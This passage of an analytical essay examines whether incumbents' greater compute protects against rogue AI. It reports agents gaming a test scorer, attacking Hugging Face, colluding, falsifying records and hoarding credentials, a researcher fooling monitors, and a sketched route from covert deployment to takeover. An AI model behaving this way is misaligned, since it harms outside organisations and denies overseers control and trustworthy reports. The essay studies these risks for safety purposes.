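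They also model a ground invasion, in which the defenders spread out along a border and the attacker masses at a few points. Suppose breaking through takes B times the defenders' strength at that point. An attacker of strength A can then beat defenders of strength D, spread over N points, only if

A > B × D / N

If B is 2, an attacker with 1% of the defenders' strength needs a border with more than 200 points. At a disadvantage of 100,000 to 1, it needs more than 200,000. The internet has far more machines than that, so defenders who had to divide their strength among them would be spread very thin. But one software fix can protect every customer who installs it, so the defenders' resources may protect much more in software than on a battlefield.

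In missile defence, by contrast, larger numbers on both sides keep favouring the attacker unless a ship can surround itself with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. If each interceptor hits 70% of the time and the ship fires two at each missile, 9% of missiles get through, which is about one in an attack of ten and 90 in an attack of a thousand. More interceptors per missile still help the ship a great deal, since with five only about 0.24% get through.

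A rogue AI with a constant share of the world's compute could therefore become more or less dangerous as the total grows. If its attack resembles a search for flaws, growth on both sides eventually helps the defenders. But growth helps the attacker if the attack resembles a missile attack, and the defenders would then need an ever larger lead to stay equally safe.

### Finding flaws and closing them

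There is more evidence about AI in software attacks than in any of the other kinds of conflict. According to *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, attackers have long had the advantage in software, and AI agents could increase it. The agents can be useful even if they are only faster than human hackers, for example, or can attack more targets at once. Bengio's FAQ adds that current defences deal with single pieces of code that a person has carefully written, and might cope badly with many different programs launched together.

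Project Glasswing tried to give defenders a head start by giving them access to Claude Mythos Preview, probably several months before anyone could download a comparable open model. In the example with 1,000 flaws, an attacker who later found 100 of them would have 90 zero-days if defenders had found 100 flaws during that head start, but 10 if they had found 900.

Mozilla has reported that Mythos found a great many bugs. According to a forum post, *the dual use gap*, Mozilla concluded roughly that the number of defects may be finite and that AI may at last be able to find them all. If so, defenders would be in the last row of the table. But GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on recent versions of Firefox, Mozilla's browser, so Firefox may still be some way from that point, unless the attacks used flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in newer versions.

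After defenders find a flaw, someone still has to write a fix and every owner has to install it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main model leaves out these steps and treats a flaw as closed once defenders know about it. Conficker spread widely through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Even if defenders find all 1,000 flaws, a machine whose owner installs no fixes will still have all 1,000. It may even be less safe than before, because a published fix helps attackers work out where the flaw was.

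The forum post makes a related objection to the idea that good AI beats bad AI. Defensive AI helps only defenders who have access to it, the right staff and enough time to respond. If AI makes attackers and defenders better by the same factor, an organisation that gets none of the defensive benefit still faces stronger attackers. The security professional who doubted most companies' defences was similarly concerned that IT departments rarely used even the simple tools that find the worst weaknesses.

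The incumbents could use some of their wealth to reduce this problem. They could pay people to repair old systems in hospitals, send out fixes that install automatically, and replace machines that no longer receive fixes. This work requires no new scientific discovery, but it is slow, and much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. A coalition with ample resources may therefore still do too little of it.

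### Attacks on people

Biological weapons are Bengio's main example of a method that favours the attacker. He says somebody could develop one in secret and release it all at once, while defenders would have to look for a cure as the disease spread. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests why defence could be expensive. Unlike a software fix, a vaccine needs factories to make it and people to deliver it. Even at an illustrative $10 a person, protecting eight billion people would cost $80 billion, and the attacker's costs would not rise with the number of people it threatened.

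According to Bengio, human armies have mostly avoided these weapons because they might also harm their users, but that risk would not deter a rogue AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Many rogue AIs would still have a reason not to use them, because their chips depend on people to run power stations and replace broken parts. An AI that only wanted more copies of itself could lose all of them in such an attack. This protection is weaker against an AI that does not care about its own survival, and it would disappear if robots could do the work.

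The attack would also require physical work, so a rogue AI would probably need human help, although Bengio thinks it could pay people or manipulate them into helping. States and firms can do a good deal at this stage. Bengio suggests making it harder to order synthetic biology products without registering as a trusted person, and using AI to detect pathogens. These measures are probably much cheaper than protecting everyone after a pathogen is released, but they have to work nearly every time.

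### The conquistadors

Small groups have sometimes taken control of large societies. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from three cases that a small AI might do so too. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and two years later had conquered the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor in an ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 had carried out a Portuguese plan to seize key ports around the Indian Ocean.

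Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of this. The Spanish had steel armour, horses and guns, but these were far from invincible, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. He suspects the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of this kind of war. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, for instance, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for over a century. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and is unsure of the explanation.

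Others replied that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox killed many people on all sides in Mexico, and the Inca empire was suffering both a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that small forces could win at least in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories of the subject. Afonso's case supports him, since plague and civil war played no part in it. But Afonso had more help from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and he wanted only to hold ports, not to rule the empires around them.

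Local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors in the final assault on the Aztec capital. The Spanish were about 1% of their own side, which was roughly as large as the army it fought. Allies were also crucial to Afonso. So these cases are weak evidence that a small force can beat a large one by itself, but much better evidence that a small group can assemble a large force and end up in charge of it.

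A rogue AI might try something similar. Kokotajlo imagines one group of people with AI advisers defeating another, and the advisers then turning out to be the real rulers. In that case, counting the rogue AI's own chips beforehand would have greatly understated its strength. The aligned coalition would be especially vulnerable if its members distrusted one another, because each might accept a rogue AI's help against a rival.

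The comparison fits some rogue AIs much better than others. Kokotajlo describes the conquerors as somewhat better than their opponents in technology and cunning, but a lineage that relies on open-weight models would be months behind. The Aztecs also could not copy Cortés to advise them, whereas the incumbents could run any model a rogue AI had stolen from them, and on far more chips. The precedents are therefore more worrying if one AI suddenly gets well ahead of all the others, as Bengio fears.

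### Damage, extortion and control

The protection incumbents get from their greater resources depends on the rogue AI's goal. If it only wants to cause damage, it can pick the weakest target and does not have to hold anything afterwards. The incumbents' extra chips do little for a hospital with unpatched computers unless somebody uses those chips to protect it. Greater resources help more after the attack, when a rich society can restore its systems from backups, send staff from elsewhere and search for the attacker. This makes it easier to recover from most damage, although deaths are irreversible.

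Extortion is harder because the victim has to believe the threat and also believe that paying will end it. If refusing carries a probability p of losing L, a victim who considers only the present threat should be willing to pay up to

p × L

Suppose a rogue AI threatened $200 billion of damage and governments thought it had a 5% chance of succeeding. By this formula they would pay up to $10 billion, about the yearly rent of 2.9% of the world's compute in the earlier example. Wealth can be a weakness here because, as Christiano points out, the majority has more to lose from a threat. But governments also have to consider that paying would help fund the next threat. They could refuse and spend the $10 billion on repairs and on finding the AI's copies. They could also pay and then try to freeze the money, as investigators did with much of what thieves took from Binance. A single company with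 its files locked has fewer options, so rogue AI would probably do better at extorting many small victims than at extorting a state.

Taking control requires much more than either. A rogue AI that seized a data centre or a government would have to keep it, and would then be the one defending many places at once. Its opponents could choose where to attack, cut off power or supplies, and use most of the world's chips for planning. They would therefore keep most of their advantage in a long struggle, if they survived the first attack and enough of them stayed on the same side. An attack that killed most people could remove that advantage without the rogue AI having to win a long struggle, but it would then need another way to keep its chips running.

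## When the incumbents' own resources turn rogue

Every comparison so far has counted the incumbents' chips on the coalition's side, which assumes that the incumbents' own AI stays loyal. People who worry about AI risk mostly doubt this, so the resource argument assumes the point in dispute. The incumbents' lead in chips will reassure someone who already trusts their AI, but anyone who doesn't will see those chips as the largest resource a rogue AI could get. This is partly why Ngo worried more about AI subverting institutions from inside than about escaped copies.

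### A defection of one part in a thousand

Suppose that rogue AI outside the incumbents holds a share s of the world's compute, and that a fraction f of everyone else's compute then starts working for it. Rogue resources grow by a factor of

1 + f(1 − s)/s

If s is 1 in 100,000 and f is 1 in 1,000, the factor is about 101. The table uses the earlier hypothetical world of 20 million chips, where the outside lineage starts with 200.

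| Fraction of the incumbents' chips that defects | Chips that defect | Growth in rogue resources | Coalition's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | 100,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 2-fold | 50,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 101-fold | 990 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 200,000 | 1,000-fold | 99 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 million | 10,000-fold | 9 to 1 |

A lineage that doubled every three months and never lost a copy would need 20 months to grow 101-fold. The defecting chips would also be better than most of what the lineage could collect on its own, because they sit in data centres with fast connections and may already be running frontier models.

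If a thousandth of the coalition's compute went rogue, the coalition would still have 990 times as much as rogue AI. This loss would hardly matter if the result depended on a long contest. It would matter far more if some serious harm required a fixed amount of compute, because rogue AI could go from well below that amount to well above it in a day.

The length of the defection matters just as much. In one day, 20,000 chips do as much computing as 200 chips do in 100 days. If the owners ended the defection within an hour, the rogue AI would gain only about as much computing as 200 chips do in four days.

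Anthropic listed nine ways its models might contribute to sabotage, according to METR's review of the company's 2025 pilot risk report. In one, a model escapes with its own weights. In others, it keeps running secretly inside the company, poisons the training data of later models, or sabotages decisions in a major government. The resource argument depends on what the rogue AI gains in each case and whether the owner can take it back.

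### Stolen weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities but no chips. The outside lineage in the example could run eight copies of a stolen trillion-parameter model on its 200 chips, and more chips would be as hard to get as before. The developer can shut down its own copies and cut off the thief's access to its systems, but it can't delete the stolen file from someone else's disk. To stop a stolen copy, the developer or the police have to find the machine it runs on.

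Companies protect their model weights very differently. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to weights as of May 2026. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, while Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had no publicly known rule of this kind. Such rules matter a good deal for any developer's unreleased models, though little for DeepSeek's open-weight models, which anyone can download.

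A two-person rule should stop an AI agent that has only one employee's permissions. It protects less well against a foreign government with several people inside the company, or against an agent that persuades the second person. It would also fail if the company let an AI system give the second approval and that system shared the agent's aims. This seems a fairly modest level of security for files that a thief has to copy only once.

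### Machines taken over from outside

An attacker who breaks into somebody else's machines gains chips, and often the owner's data and passwords too. Even a short takeover of a large data centre would be valuable. One hour on the 700,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle would provide as much compute as almost five months on the lineage's 200 chips.

The operator would soon end an open takeover by cutting the power. The decision is harder if the rogue AI is hiding on a few machines. Switching off the whole site would also cut off every legitimate customer, so the operator might search for the intruder first. Neglected computers can stay under an attacker's control for years, as some infected with Conficker did, but few can run a capable model.

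Crawley and Tanaka add that a rogue population can grow by recruiting AI systems that are already running. These recruits need no new machines, and their owners keep paying for the chips. Defences against intruders do not help much, because the recruits are already inside.

### Unauthorised agents inside a developer

A *rogue deployment* is a group of AI agents running on an organisation's machines without its knowledge or authorisation. It needs no income, because the organisation pays for the chips and electricity. If it kept a constant fraction of a developer's compute, its compute would grow as fast as the developer's.

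Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study this danger in early 2026. They gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, concludes that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments.

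These deployments would have been very small. An agent could get roughly as much compute as the employee it worked for, according to 80,000 Hours, and at Anthropic an unnoticed deployment might have run about one copy of a frontier model. At 25 chips per copy, that is an eighth of the chips the outside lineage holds in the example.

The likely motive was also fairly ordinary, since more compute makes a task easier to finish. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

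To find out whether such an agent would have the opportunity, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile Claude. He disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to his notes, while they can read much of a model's reasoning. METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes. He expected Anthropic to catch a misaligned model within a few days, or at most weeks. Anthropic's best internal models were also poor at planning this kind of attack. When he tested whether they could tell his effective strategies from his ineffective ones, they did little better than chance.

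The resource argument depends most on whether the agents could have kept a deployment going. METR found that they could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. This is more reassuring for a company that already suspects a problem than for one that has not started looking.

METR also made concessions to get this much access. Any company could have withdrawn without METR announcing it, and METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither central nor solidly defensible. This probably makes the report a little too favorable to the companies, though METR stands by its conclusions. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026.

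### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months after METR published the report, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another. Some of their tasks had accidentally been made impossible.

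Some agents found a way to exchange messages anyway. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 participating agents, which sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and a few acted as coordinators. One coordinator gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

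The agents had already worked out the answers to the test, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. METR thinks this was the main reason for the attack, and that stealing answers mattered less. But OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

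According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories from 11 to 13 July. A large fraction of the agents stopped early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, though METR could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

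The agents controlled some of Hugging Face's servers for about two days. Those servers process datasets, while the agents' reasoning ran on OpenAI's chips throughout. The larger resource they diverted was OpenAI's compute, which they used for purposes that nobody at OpenAI had set.

METR's account is based on six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts. Its staff had to analyse most of the transcripts with AI systems that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove private information before publication. Two of the three investigators, Wijk and Greenblatt, had argued against Ngo in 2024 that rogue AI might be hard to cut off from chips.

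Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which major developers' agents faked results, escaped from tests or went against what their users wanted.

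### One flaw in every copy

Copies of the same model tend to behave alike in the same situation. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part in the attack. The situation also mattered a great deal. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A model can therefore seem loyal in nearly all of its work, yet many of its copies can go wrong at once when they face the same circumstances.

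Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, and each has a 0.1% chance of defecting in some crisis. The expected number of defectors is 10, whether or not the copies act independently. If they do, the company will almost certainly face between 1 and 20 defectors and can shut them down one by one. If the same hidden flaw determines what they all do, there is a 99.9% chance that none defects and a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 do. A test on a few copies in ordinary conditions would probably reveal nothing in either case.

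A flaw shared by all copies of a model could give rogue AI far more compute than the other kinds of defection. If one model ran on a tenth of the incumbents' chips and 1% of its copies defected, rogue AI would gain a thousandth of all the incumbents' chips, as in the 101-fold example. If every copy defected, it would gain the full tenth.

The owner would still control the power and could withdraw the model. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down the research model mainly responsible, along with the rest of its family. It reported that all their work had stopped by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It also stopped work on models derived from the main one. But only a few OpenAI staff had used this model. Withdrawing one that hospitals, banks and ministries depend on would be much harder, especially if the same model did most of the company's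 security work.

Replacing the model may not be enough either. On 19 July, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found access material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. One generation of models can therefore pass resources to the next, even if the next was trained differently. If the first generation also helps to train its successor, the flaw could spread too.

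One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, described how this might end in a takeover. Agents set up a covert deployment inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. The company keeps adding chips and training better models, and the agents recruit those models into their group. As the company hands more of its work to the models, the group gains control of how the company develops AI. By then, governments may depend on the same systems. In August 2026, the investigator thought frontier agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

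This is one person's forecast, and its least developed part is the step from controlling a company to controlling a government. But if the first steps worked, the group would not have to match the incumbents' spending, because that spending would already serve the group.

### The motive was a test score

Many people found the July attack less frightening once they learned what the agents were trying to do. Fortune (2026) described them as completing a task without knowing that it was hacking, and a Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has little reason to keep a stolen server afterwards, so the resources it takes should return to their owner fairly soon.

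METR's later findings support only part of this. The agents were trying to pass the test, but they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and most of those on the board joined anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some agents that left the group on ethical grounds, and a few that tried to stop others from transferring private data.

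Their aims also changed within days. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access, passwords and information that might help the group. Others took part in experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks. This behavior is still far from seeking independence, but an agent that gathers resources for a group is harder to predict than one that only pursues its own score.

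The agents also worked on ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries. All the examples it saw were small tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The same skills would be more dangerous in an agent that wanted to stay hidden from its developer.

### How the owners regained control

OpenAI regained control quickly once it understood what was happening. Within about a day of the alert on 19 July, it had stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and closed the channels they used for messages. This fits METR's earlier finding that agents could not withstand a determined shutdown.

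An internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, 55 days before the company began to contain them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In 55 days, a thousandth of the world's chips under rogue control would do as much computing as the outside lineage's 200 chips could do in 15 years.

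The delay would probably be shorter now. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. It has also moved the weights of the models involved into restricted storage, though only after agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The new controls did not prevent another escape before OpenAI's September pause.

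The July agents were also easier to find because they made little effort to hide from people. The recovery is therefore good evidence that an owner can switch off a large group of agents once it has found them, but weaker evidence that it would find a group that tried to hide in time to stop it.

### Different models and independent monitors

Shared flaws would do less damage if the incumbents used AI from several developers. Suppose that each developer has a 2% chance per year of all its models turning rogue together. If one developer supplied all the incumbents, they would have a 2% chance of losing all their AI in a given year. If they used five developers whose models failed independently, that chance would fall to about 3 in a billion.

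But the chance of losing at least one rises to

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Variety among the incumbents' AIs makes a total defeat much less likely but a very large defection more likely. If the AIs running on one fifth of the incumbents' compute defected, they would have about 20,000 times as much compute as the outside lineage in the example. The loyal AIs would still have four times as much as the defectors, which might be enough to win a long contest but not to prevent a quick attack.

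The five developers would not really be independent, either. They use similar training methods and data, and METR's incidents involve agents from several of them. If similar training produced the same flaw in all of their agents, five suppliers could offer little more protection than one.

Monitors raise a similar problem. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1% of its jobs and a monitor misses 5% of those attempts. If the monitor's mistakes are independent of the agent's, harmful attempts go unnoticed in only 0.05% of jobs. If the monitor is instead a copy of the agent and overlooks whatever the agent is willing to do, the figure is 1%, or 20 times as high.

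AI companies mostly monitor their models with their own models, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because getting permission to use a competitor's is a hassle. This can work if the company regularly plants examples of bad behaviour and checks that the monitor reports them. But as of May 2026, companies did little of this testing because they did not yet consider collusion between their models a serious problem. A monitor that recognised the planted examples could also report those and ignore real bad behaviour. A competitor's model would be less likely to share the monitored model's flaws, but the company would have to let that model read some of the company's most secret research.
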